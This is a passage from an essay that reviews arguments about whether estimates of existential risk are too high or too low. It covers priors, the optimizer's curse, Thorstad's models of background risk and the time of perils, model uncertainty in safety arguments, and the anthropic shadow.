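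Karnofsky applied the formula to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people unless he is given a few dollars. People commonly assign a 0.01 per cent chance that the stranger is telling the truth, which still leaves an enormous expected harm if the number is large enough. Karnofsky instead assumed a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a claim of size X whose error is also about X. The adjusted value is then X / (X² + 1), which gets smaller as large claims get larger. A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001.

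That result requires a normal prior in ordinary units, which treats huge values as almost impossible. If the prior is normal in orders of magnitude and the error spread is fixed, a bigger claim always leads to a higher adjusted estimate. In a reply to Karnofsky, Ord accepted that people should adjust their estimates towards a prior, but said that neither prior was right for cases like the mugging. Karnofsky thought that both were reasonable approximations and that most of his argument didn't depend on them.

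The choice of prior matters a great deal for astronomical estimates. Suppose an estimate is 20 orders of magnitude above the median, with an error spread of 2. A normal prior shrinks it to 4 orders of magnitude above the median. A prior with the same spread as the normal one, but with tails that fall off exponentially with the number of orders of magnitude, shrinks it only to about 14. Experience with ordinary charities provides very little evidence about which prior is right, because the two differ mainly in the probabilities they assign to kinds of programmes that nobody has observed.

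Karnofsky's argument works best against people who multiply guesses and take the answer literally. It has less force against someone like Ord, whose 1 in 10 estimate for AI risk is an overall judgement. If he has already allowed for how rarely such catastrophes happen, shrinking his figure towards the same base rate would count that evidence twice. Yudkowsky also thought the argument didn't apply to him. He commented that he had repeatedly told colleagues to stop appealing to small probabilities of large impacts, and that he thought the probability of a large impact from AI was high.

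### Why careful estimates usually fall

After a week of desk research, the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), which looks for promising causes, estimated that lobbying for smaller nuclear arsenals was about 5,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. Its *Shallow Report on Nuclear War Arsenal Limitation* warned that this figure "will almost certainly fall" with deeper research, both because CEARCH's earlier estimates had fallen and because of the optimizer's curse. The figure did not depend on the value of a vast future, because CEARCH left out people who would otherwise never exist. Including them would have multiplied the result by only 6.4.

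CEARCH never did the deeper research. It later said it had dropped the cause, partly because it suspected the estimate would fall, perhaps by a couple of orders of magnitude. Grilo calculated that averaging the estimates of one input differently would cut CEARCH's figure from 5,247 times GiveWell's cost-effectiveness to 3 per cent of it. CEARCH replied that it had generally come to prefer his kind of average where estimates differ only in method, and that the report was out of date.

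GiveWell had a similar experience. Karnofsky wrote in 2011 that the more closely his staff examined a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more unwarranted optimism they found. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* recounts that soon afterwards the staff found major problems in one of the most prominent sources of such estimates for aid.

A risk estimate can be almost certain to fall without being too high. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that some danger carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction, and a 99 per cent chance that its risk is near zero. The right estimate is 0.1 per cent. If researchers then settle the question, the estimate will fall 99 times in 100. The other time it will rise a hundredfold, which balances the falls. Grilo accepts that falling estimates are often only weak evidence of overestimation.

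Counting falls therefore provides very little evidence about whether estimates are too high. A hundred falls in a row, on a hundred questions like this one, would happen 37 per cent of the time if the estimates were right and 90 per cent of the time if they were ten times too high, which shifts the odds by a factor of only 2.5. It is more useful to test whether estimates fall on average, taking the size of each change into account. For extinction risks, that average depends on rare large rises that we may not have seen yet.

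The estimates that people revisit are also a skewed sample. CEARCH planned deeper research on this cause because its estimated cost-effectiveness had passed a threshold of ten times GiveWell's. A rule like this selects estimates that are too high by chance for further study, which then lowers them, and leaves out estimates that are too low. This selection would produce roughly the record of falling estimates that CEARCH has, even if its first guesses were right on average across all the causes it looked at.

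Estimates that pass the filter still shouldn't be taken literally. Someone who expects her own estimate to fall on average should lower it now. CEARCH could reasonably leave its estimate unadjusted while it was only deciding what to study next, but a donor who compared the unadjusted 5,000 with the estimate for a well-tested charity would be making the mistake Karnofsky described.

### Which factor is too high

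The optimizer's curse inflates the estimated cost-effectiveness of whichever cause a donor chooses. But cost-effectiveness is a product of several factors, and the curse does not show which of them is too high. In CEARCH's case, it is probably not the risk. An earlier CEARCH analysis found abolishing nuclear weapons only 40 per cent as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities. CEARCH explains that the increase to 5,000 times came from judging arms limits far easier to achieve than abolition, even though its estimate of the total benefit of removing the danger had fallen by a factor of ten. The author suspected that the estimated chance of successful lobbying was still too high, possibly by another factor of ten.

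On average, the factor with the noisiest estimates accounts for most of the overestimate. For example, a donor might choose among ten equally good programmes by multiplying, for each one, estimates of the size of a risk and the share of it that a dollar removes. If errors in the risk have a spread of 1 order of magnitude and errors in the share have a spread of 2, the winner's estimated cost-effectiveness will be about 3.4 orders of magnitude too high on average. Only a fifth of those orders of magnitude come from the risk estimate, which will be too high by a factor of about five. The value of the future doesn't affect this choice, because it is the same for every programme. But errors in it can decide the choice when the donor compares these programmes with malaria charities.

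Ord's total of 1 in 6 mostly avoids the winner's curse because he combined the risks on his list instead of picking the largest. The curse does affect a donor who singles out AI because its figure is the highest. If Ord's "factor of 3" is about one standard deviation, and the true risks are about as close together as his top rows, the highest figure will typically be too high by a factor of about two, so AI's 1 in 10 would become 1 in 20. The curse would overstate the leading risk a hundredfold only if the estimates were much noisier, with errors of around two orders of magnitude on four risks that were about equal.

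## Errors in the value of reducing risk, and whether they raise the risk figure

A cost-effectiveness estimate can also be too high because the analyst overstates the value of a given cut in risk. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023; published in *Ethics* in 2024 without "Three" in the title) describes three such errors, none of which affects the probability of a catastrophe.

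### The three mistakes

One mistake is to use cumulative risk where period risk should be used. Period risk is the chance of a catastrophe within one stretch of time, such as a century. Cumulative risk is the chance of at least one over the whole future, which is 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ if the risk is r in each of N centuries. Bostrom valued a cut of one millionth of one percentage point at 10⁸ lives by multiplying it by the 10¹⁶ lives of his Earth-only future, so he must have meant cumulative risk. That future lasts ten million centuries. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, humanity would need a risk below about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than the 20 per cent that pessimists suggest for this century. (Thorstad prints 1.6 in a million, but his formula gives 1.8.) Achieving Bostrom's cut would therefore take enormous progress, most of it by people who don't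 exist yet.

This criticism is strongest if later risk will stay high unless somebody acts now. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to put the chance of surviving a billion years either very high or very low. If humanity, having survived this century, has an even chance of surviving all later ones, then lowering this century's risk by two in a hundred million lowers cumulative risk by one in a hundred million, and Bostrom's calculation is nearly right.

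Another mistake is to ignore background risk, the existential risk that remains from other sources after one is reduced. Thorstad's example is Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity estimate, which assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years. One of their methods gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad supposes that total risk is 20 per cent in every century and that the spending reduces biological risk only in this one. Surviving this century then secures about five centuries on average, rather than 10,000. The same spending saves one two-thousandth as many years of life, at a cost of $35,000 to $100,000 each, compared with roughly $100 for the best global health charities.

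The size of this correction depends on a risk figure that Thorstad rejects. With a total risk of 1 per cent a century, the cost is $1,800 to $5,000. With his own rough figure of 1 in 600, it would be about $300 to $830, which is still worse than the charities, but by a much smaller margin.

Analysts also go wrong, he argues, when they estimate the future population by asking how many people the Earth or the galaxy could hold. MacAskill represents humanity with stick figures that each stand for ten billion lives. About ten figures cover everyone who has lived so far, and five million more would follow if ten billion people at a time lived on Earth for another 500 million years. But people long ago stopped having as many children as they could feed. Women worldwide now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and most developed countries have been below the replacement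 rate for decades. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears projected that if the average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever live, or two to three stick figures. At 1.8, the total is still only about 30 billion.

Thorstad considers two reasons why the decline might reverse. Groups with high fertility could come to dominate the population, but their birth rates are also falling, and children don't reliably inherit their parents' attitudes to family size. Technology could make children easier to raise, but washing machines and disposable nappies did not stop the decline. He allows that the projection may still be wrong. That possibility matters a great deal for the expected value, because a 1 per cent chance of MacAskill's five million stick figures is worth 50,000 of them.

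The correction reduces the value of survival even in optimistic scenarios. Christian Tarsney modelled a civilisation that starts to settle the stars in a thousand years and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. On his assumptions, spending a million dollars on human survival does more good than spending it on global health if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3 per cent a century. When Thorstad assumed that settlers would spend a thousand years filling each planet before moving on, the threshold fell to about 0.15 per cent.

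### Why the level of risk can cancel out

Background risk has an odd consequence, which Thorstad works out in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* by extending a model of Ord's and Thomas Adamczewski's. Each century is worth v if humanity survives it. The chance of extinction is r in every century, and there are no other kinds of existential catastrophe. The expected value of the future is then:

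**v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r**

At a risk of 20 per cent this is only 4v, or four centuries' worth. At 0.1 per cent it is 999v.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risk alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it secures this century's v and a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which together make v/r. So the gain is:

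**f × r × v/r = f × v**

The risk, r, cancels out, so the gain does not depend on it. If r is 20 per cent and the proportional reduction, f, is 10 per cent, the chance of survival rises from 80 to 82 per cent. Survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.02 × 5v = 0.1v. If r is 2 per cent, the chance of survival rises by only 0.2 percentage points, but survival is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.1v. A higher risk means there is more danger to remove but a shorter future to save, and the two effects offset each other exactly.

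Cutting existential risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. If v is the value of the present century, lowering the risk by 0.1 points is worth 0.5v when the risk is 0.2 per cent, but 0.005v when it is 20 per cent. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, tests several changes to the model that might make reducing risk astronomically valuable even when risk is high, and most do not. If the value of a century grows with the square of time, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5v at a risk of 20 per cent and almost 50,000v at 0.2 per cent, so growth adds far more value when risk is low. If every century is instead worth v, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth in all centuries adds only five-ninths of v. Thorstad concludes that belief in high existential risk threatens the claim that reducing it is astronomically important.

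Reducing existential risk can have large value even if that value isn't astronomical. Take the imaginary $3 billion programme that removes one-hundredth of a 1 in 10 risk from AI, and suppose that Ord's total risk of 1 in 6 recurs every century. The programme lowers this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points, and survival is worth an expected six centuries. At ten billion lives a century, the programme saves an expected 60 million lives, at $50 each. Under Bostrom's Earth-only future, it saves 3,300 lives per dollar. Assuming constant risk therefore lowers the estimate by about five orders of magnitude. The cost per life is still one-hundredth of the $5,000 for malaria nets, provided that the programme works and future lives count in full.

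### If the danger passes

The result changes if risk is high now but later falls. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a high-risk period the time of perils. If this century's risk is still 20 per cent but risk falls permanently to 0.1 per cent from the next century, surviving this century is worth 1,000v. A 10 per cent cut in this century's risk then gains 0.02 × 1,000v = 20v, 200 times as much as before. If this century's risk is only 2 per cent, the same proportional cut gains 2v. This century's risk no longer cancels out of the calculation, because survivors don't face the same risk in later centuries.

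Reducing risk is worth less the longer the dangerous period lasts. The table gives the value of a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk when the risk is 20 per cent throughout that period. The one-century row follows from Thorstad's formula, and the other rows are his own figures.

| Length of the time of perils | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
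| 1 century | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

So the work has astronomical value only if the danger passes within a few centuries and later risk is extremely low.

### Who has a reason to exaggerate

If risk is constant over time, exaggerating it doesn't make reducing it look more valuable. Doubling the estimate leaves the value of the work unchanged if the work removes a given fraction of the risk, and halves that value if the work removes a given number of percentage points. Critics suspect that people inflate risk estimates to make their work look important, but this would succeed only with someone who also assumes a time of perils, in which risk is high now and falls later. This assumption is easy to miss in simple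 estimates of lives saved per dollar, because they hold the value of the future fixed while the risk figure changes.

Even in a time of perils, an advocate could exaggerate the risk so much that reducing it seems less valuable. If the danger lasts N centuries, with the same risk in each, the gain from reducing risk is greatest when the risk is about 1 in N. Above that, the gain falls because humanity becomes too unlikely to reach safety. With ten dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1 per cent, cutting risk by a tenth is worth about 0.9v at a risk of 1 per cent, 3.9v at 10 per cent and 2.8v at 20 per cent.

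Advocates for a single cause have a motive to raise their risk estimate whether or not they assume a time of perils. If AI makes up a share s of a constant total risk, removing a fraction f of the AI risk adds f × s × v. If all other sources come to 7 per cent a century, raising the AI estimate from 1 to 10 per cent raises AI's share from about 13 to 59 per cent and makes work on AI look almost five times as valuable. The incentive is limited because a cause's share can't exceed 100 per cent.

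Someone who assumes a time of perils can raise the estimated value of reducing risk more by being optimistic about later centuries than by being pessimistic about this one. Raising the estimate of this century's risk from 20 per cent to the maximum of 100 per cent multiplies that value by five, while lowering the estimate of later risk from 0.1 per cent to one in a million multiplies it by a thousand. Claims about future safety therefore deserve at least as much scrutiny for motivated reasoning as claims about current risk.

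Whether people have a motive to exaggerate risk depends on how they think risk affects the value of reducing it, and few have done the algebra. Thorstad observes that a higher risk naively seems to make prevention more important, so many people in this debate may have been arguing for their opponents' side. Anyone with that naive belief has a motive to exaggerate the risk, whichever assumptions are correct. Ord and several other pessimists expect a time of perils, so for them the motive would also be sound, though that doesn't show that it changed their estimates.

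### Whether safety is coming

Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. Pessimists say that new technology has made this century dangerous, but later centuries will presumably have even more powerful technology, so pessimists need some reason to expect that people will learn to manage it.

Sagan and Ord hope humanity will become wiser, which would include building better institutions. Ord compares humanity to a young person and suggests it may yet acquire patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad questions whether such virtues would reduce risk enough. A country with 5 per cent of the world's people bears about a twentieth of the harm from a global catastrophe, so a united world would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent one. That would help, but pessimists need risk to fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Thorstad also doubts that voters would tolerate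 a government much more patient than they are.

Thorstad thinks an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner is probably the best available. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their resources on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that consumption drives risk in this model, whereas the pessimists mostly fear technology. Safety research can also create dangers. A system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could deflect them towards it, and Ord himself is wary of developing one. Finally, the model assumes that societies allocate resources well, but countries tend to leave others to pay for global safety.

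Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimated the total risk from natural causes at only 1 in 10,000. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that an AI able to take over the Earth would be unable to deal with a few colonists on Mars. Colonies around distant stars might be safer, because a disaster would take years to reach them, but humanity probably won't have any for millennia.

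Bostrom has suggested that a single entity equipped with advanced AI might take control of civilisation and manage its remaining risks. Thorstad gives this argument only a footnote and says the questions it raises are too difficult to settle in a paper. The omission matters because AI is the largest risk in Ord's table. Someone who thinks AI could soon be powerful enough to end humanity has some reason to think a well-behaved version could be powerful enough to protect it. If so, humanity would have to survive the danger of an AI catastrophe once, rather than in every century.

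### A small chance of a safe future

Chappell replies that even if the hypothesis is probably false, it can still account for most of the expected value of reducing risk. Suppose that risk is 20 per cent this century and then falls by five orders of magnitude, to two in a million per century. Cutting this century's risk by 10 per cent is then worth 10,000v. A 1 per cent chance of such a future contributes 100v to the expected gain, a thousand times the 0.1v from constant risk. The safe future would contribute less than the dangerous one only if its probability were below about 1 in 100,000.

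Thorstad calls this move the "nontrivial probability gambit", and objects that people make it without offering new evidence for the probability. Anyone can name a future with enormous stakes. His example is a "time of carols", in which everybody is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and he says he would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The time of perils also requires risk to be very high now, to fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then to stay low without exception for a million or a billion years. He thinks it far from obvious that all these claims together have a probability near 1 per cent.

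He adds that repeating the move quickly shrinks the expected gain. An advocate might give a 1 per cent chance each to the time of perils, an enormous future population, and the ethical theory that makes those people matter. If the three are independent, together they divide the expected gain by a million. An estimate that begins with 10⁵² lives would still be large after many such divisions, but one based on a future confined to the Earth would not.

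A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the comparison with carols is unfair in one respect. Most people want humanity to survive, and probably will continue to, so many of them will work towards a safe future, whereas nobody is working towards the carols. The four claims are also connected, since whatever lowered risk that much might well keep it low. Someone would need to know a great deal about the politics and technology of later centuries to be 99.999 per cent sure that no such future is coming. Thorstad doesn't claim to know this, but he puts the burden of proof on those who propose the scenario. Chappell thinks a confident dismissal needs an argument too.

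### How long the benefit lasts

Grilo's objection, that preventing extinction mostly just delays it a little, would apply even if a safe future were likely. Suppose that ten billion people face a 10 per cent chance of extinction over the next decade and none afterwards. A programme could remove all of that risk and still be nearly worthless if it only delayed extinction by a second, to just after the decade ended. That would add 317 years of human life in total. Grilo compares the probability taken away from extinction to a pen that vanishes from his desk during the ten minutes he is out of the room. He would look for it around the house, not 180 million kilometres away, though light could have travelled that far.

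In reply, a commenter described a 1 per cent chance that the universe ends immediately, with no effect otherwise. Removing that chance would raise the expected value of the future by about 1 per cent, however large that value is. Grilo accepted this but said that removing such a risk would be practically impossible. The commenter also gave the example of childbirth, saying that it takes up about a millionth of a person's life, yet good care during it can add decades to that life.

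Grilo supposes, for illustration, that an intervention's effect on the probability of each future decays exponentially with the number of lives in it. The benefit from a future of 10⁵² lives is then effectively zero, but the decay is so steep that the benefit from a future of a thousand lives would be too, so his conclusion comes from the rate of decay he chose. Grilo also says he knows of no intervention with a measured benefit that has lasted more than a few centuries. This is better evidence, but still weak, because hardly anyone could have measured such a benefit.

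How long the benefit lasts probably depends on the danger. A deflected asteroid won't come back the following year, and people are then about as safe as if it had never existed, but a government that talks its rival out of a nuclear war may face the same crisis a decade later. Grilo's objection is therefore much more persuasive for the war than for the asteroid.

### Catastrophes that leave survivors

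The usual case for giving priority to preventing extinction also assumes that humanity would recover from anything less. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between killing 99 per cent of people and killing everyone is greater than the difference between peace and killing 99 per cent, because only extinction prevents all later generations. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, test the assumption of recovery against three models of how many children people have.

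They assume that governments already spend money on preventing catastrophes, but that governments consider only people alive now. For a donor who cares about all generations, the value of an extra dollar then depends on the share of all present and future lives that would be lost in a catastrophe, divided by the share of current lives that would be lost. This ratio is 1 for extinction and lower for a catastrophe from which the population recovers.

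In a Malthusian model, where natural resources limit the population, survivors have more land each, raise more children and eventually replace the dead. If social norms determine family size instead, nothing prompts people to have larger families, so a population that falls by half stays at half of what it would have been. In the Barro–Becker model, which economists commonly use to study fertility, a shortage of workers raises wages, which makes time spent on children more costly. With standard settings, the population partly recovers from losses below 13 per cent, but larger losses grow over time. The ratio is highest when about 35 per cent of people die.

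Many disasters destroy property as well as lives. If a nuclear war killed half of all people and destroyed half of all capital, each survivor would have as much capital as before, so wages and family sizes would stay the same. The population would remain 50 per cent lower. Preventing such a war would be as cost-effective as preventing extinction.

By the same logic, saving a single life has enormous value if the person also receives an average share of the world's capital. Alexandrie and Eden put the cost at $45,000, with $5,000 for bed nets and $40,000 for capital. If saving one life permanently raises the population by the same proportion as it does today, and 10²⁴ people are still to come, then $100 creates about 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives. Greaves and MacAskill estimated 2 × 10⁸ lives for $100 spent on biosecurity.

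Alexandrie and Eden warn readers not to take this figure literally, since it requires the Barro–Becker model to hold indefinitely. Families who want many children could become more common until resources limit the population again, which would erase the effect of any earlier loss. But if effects on population persist, advocates have less reason to insist that a danger could kill everyone. On Parfit's view, an advocate gains a great deal by arguing that a war or a pandemic would leave no survivors. If losing half the population is half as bad as extinction, the advocate can make nearly as strong a case by pointing to the lesser disaster, which is also more likely.

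## The case that hard-to-check risks are underestimated

Thorstad and Grilo expect closer study to bring most risk estimates down. But an estimate that has come down a long way may now be too low, because whoever calculated it could have made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. To find the actual probability, people also have to allow for model uncertainty, the chance that the argument or model behind a figure is itself wrong. If X is the catastrophe, then:

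**P(X) = P(X if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(X if it is flawed) × P(flawed)**

Suppose a careful argument puts the risk from some experiment at 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is 1 in 10,000. Then:

(10⁻¹² × 0.999) + (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁷

The risk is about one in ten million, or 100,000 times the calculated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the calculation is wrong, so a new calculation that gave 10⁻²⁰ would leave the answer almost unchanged unless it was also less likely to be wrong. The correction matters mainly for very low figures, and would hardly change an estimate of 10 per cent.

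In a talk at Oxford, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) argues that such a number is not robust, because the estimate is far more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen. Even with a one in a billion chance that he was wrong, and a one in a billion chance of disaster if he was, the risk would be 10⁻¹⁸, 22 orders of magnitude higher than his figure.

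### How often careful arguments fail

There are no reliable statistics on mistakes in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues looked at error rates elsewhere. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but according to a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get roughly 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors. Most of those were rounding or copying slips, few of which would turn a safe experiment into a deadly one, so the chance of some flaw is much higher than the chance of a flaw that matters.

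The mistakes that matter most may lie outside the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Checking his sums would not have revealed the error, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was warming the Earth.

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in New York State, physicists considered whether it could create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps, and if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the risk estimate.

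In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out an apparent gap in the safety case. The case relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would have been around to observe it if the Earth had not survived. They repaired the argument and got a risk below 10⁻¹² a year. Ord and colleagues call the gap a demonstrated flaw in an important safety argument, though repairing it did not make the collider look any more dangerous.

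### The risk if the argument is wrong

Critics can fairly reply that nobody has checked the 1 in 10,000 in the worked example, and that the choice of that number determines the answer. The total would be 1 in 10,000 if the number were 1 in 10, and two in a trillion if it were one in a billion.

Ord and colleagues accept that people have very little idea how likely disaster is if a safety case turns out to be flawed, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who claims the probability is small. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the Large Hadron Collider. The risk of killing all 6.5 billion people then alive would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the risk of disaster given that flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they see no reason to be that confident without a further argument.

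It isn't obvious that the burden of proof falls on that side. If a safety argument turns out to be flawed, people return to the estimate they would have made without it, so the missing probability of disaster given a flawed argument is a prior. Thorstad, who already thinks extinction very unlikely, would choose a low one. Ord and colleagues do limit the worry. Dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. A collider or an engineered virus at least has a candidate mechanism.

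The missing number matters less when several independent arguments support the same conclusion. Giddings and Mangano used several arguments in their safety case for the Large Hadron Collider. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would have stopped natural ones long ago without being destroyed. If they were stable and neutral, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. If three arguments each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, all three would fail only one time in a billion. Real arguments share assumptions, so the gain is smaller.

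Halstead's work on climate change has some of this strength, because he used evidence from the Earth's much hotter past as well as models. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that he missed something important, and the existential risk is 1 per cent if he did, that adds 1 in 10,000 to his best guess of roughly 1 in 100,000. The total is about eleven times his figure and about a ninth of Ord's.

### What survivors can see

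Estimates based on the historical record may also be biased, because nobody can look back on their own species' extinction. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that the record therefore makes deadly events look rarer than they are. Its example is an eruption like that of Toba in Indonesia, which may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people some 74,000 years ago.

Suppose a catastrophic eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a million years, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Now imagine 1,000 planets like the Earth. Eruptions occur on 500 of them and kill everyone on 450. Of the 550 planets that still have inhabitants, only 50, or 1 in 11, have had an eruption. The real chance was 1 in 2, so survivors who relied on these histories would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The underestimate grows as the event becomes deadlier.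 For events that nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out the fact that survival is itself evidence. A species is much less likely to last a long time on a violent planet than on a quiet one. Suppose the same eruptions can occur in each of eleven million-year periods, and people know that they have survived all eleven and find exactly one eruption in the rocks. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11.

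| | Violent planet (1 in 2) | Quiet planet (1 in 11) | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | quiet, by 281 to 1 |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | violent, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Chance of both | 0.054% | 3.9% | quiet, by 72 to 1 |

Ćirković and colleagues' correction captures only the middle row. Survivors on a violent planet tend to have had unusually few eruptions, but they are so rare that the quiet planet is still much more likely. If eruptions were harmless, one eruption in eleven periods would also favour the quiet planet by 72 to 1. The deadliness of the eruptions therefore cancels out, and their observed frequency is as good a guide to their true rate as the observed frequency of heads is for an ordinary coin.

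Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's geology and whose existence never depended on what happened here. Nobody would tell her to correct her estimate for survival. An Earthling looking at the same rocks has the same evidence about eruptions, so he should reach the same estimate.

Philosophers may still resist Thomas's argument because it depends on how people should reason about being one observer among many possible ones, which Thomas acknowledges is contentious. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) describes the related difficulty of deciding which population we should count ourselves typical of. But the argument relies on little more than the usual rules for learning from evidence, and its opponents would have to give a reason to suspend those rules.

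If Thomas is right, Ord can infer a low natural risk from 2,000 centuries of survival without any adjustment, and the collider argument probably didn't have the gap that Tegmark and Bostrom saw in it. Their correction was modest anyway. They used the late formation of the Earth to show that events that would destroy everything nearby, such as the decay of empty space into a new state, typically happen no more than once in 2.5 billion years. Thomas uses survival directly and gets a limit of once in 4.5 billion years.

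Even if the anthropic shadow is real, it has little bearing on the debate over Ord's total, because it mainly affects estimates of natural risks. Ćirković and colleagues apply it mainly to asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and solar flares, and they say that we can generally learn little about human-made hazards from deep history. Multiplying Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks by 5.5 would raise it to about 1 in 1,800.

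### What analysts leave out

A risk model usually adds up the harm from the causes that the analyst knows how to represent, so omitting a cause tends to make the total too low. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers were experts in a mature science and knew that the stakes were high, but they had ignored reactions in lithium-7.

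Leaving things out can also make an estimate too high. An analyst who ignores that farmers can switch crops will overstate the harm from a hotter climate. Some estimates also already include an allowance for unknown risks, so adding another would count those risks twice. Ord's table, for example, lists a 1 in 30 risk from unforeseen human-made dangers, which is higher than its figures for nuclear war and climate change combined.

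Analysts who assess dangers separately can also miss the added risk when they coincide. Suppose that a great war and a severe pandemic each have a 10 per cent chance of happening this century. If only one happens, the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000, but if they coincide, it is 1 in 100. Assessing them separately gives a total risk of 1 in 50,000. If they are independent, they coincide 1 per cent of the time, and the total is about 1 in 8,500. If half of all such wars bring a pandemic with them, the total rises to about 1 in 2,000. That is about 25 times the separate estimate, though still only 0.05 per cent.

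Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk*, first posted in 2021, that the field needs to change its whole approach to studying risk. Researchers tend to take each hazard in turn and look for a way it could kill everybody. Cremer and Kemp warn that a field that looks for one hazard to kill everyone "will end up writing science fiction". They say this approach favours dangers such as AI, where people can tell a complete story because little evidence constrains it, over dangers such as climate change, where there is plenty of evidence.

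Cremer and Kemp would borrow from disaster and climate research, which divides risk into the hazard itself, the people and things exposed to it, their vulnerability, and the response. For example, a moderate volcanic eruption might do little direct harm but cause a global disaster if it cut off infrastructure that many countries depended on. Responses can also add danger. Bostrom has argued that some future technologies might require extremely intrusive surveillance and policing, and Cremer and Kemp point out that an authoritarian state could take over such a system. They would ask how much climate change raises the overall chance of extinction, given the state of the world, instead of whether it is an existential risk.

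This supports the commenters who thought Halstead had neglected cascading risks, but it gives much less support to high estimates of existential risk from AI. Cremer and Kemp's view of speculative stories about extinction is closer to Thorstad's than to Ord's.

Cremer and Kemp also object to the definition of existential risk. Under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of fair, sustainable life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe. Most people would probably not group that with nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp trace the definition to a "techno-utopian approach", which combines longtermism and transhumanism with total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. They want researchers to estimate the chance of extinction separately from deciding which futures are good, and the public to have a say in which risks are worth taking.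 This would make estimates easier to compare, but it wouldn't show whether they were too high or too low.

Treating risks as one system also makes them harder to quantify. If modest shocks could easily set off a global collapse, it is hard to explain why the wars, famines and pandemics of the past century did not. A defender can fairly answer that the world economy has become tightly connected only in recent decades, so the record is short. But the size of the effect is still unknown, because an annual risk of 1 in 1,000 and a risk of one in a million would both probably have produced no collapse in that time.

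### Reluctance to raise an alarm

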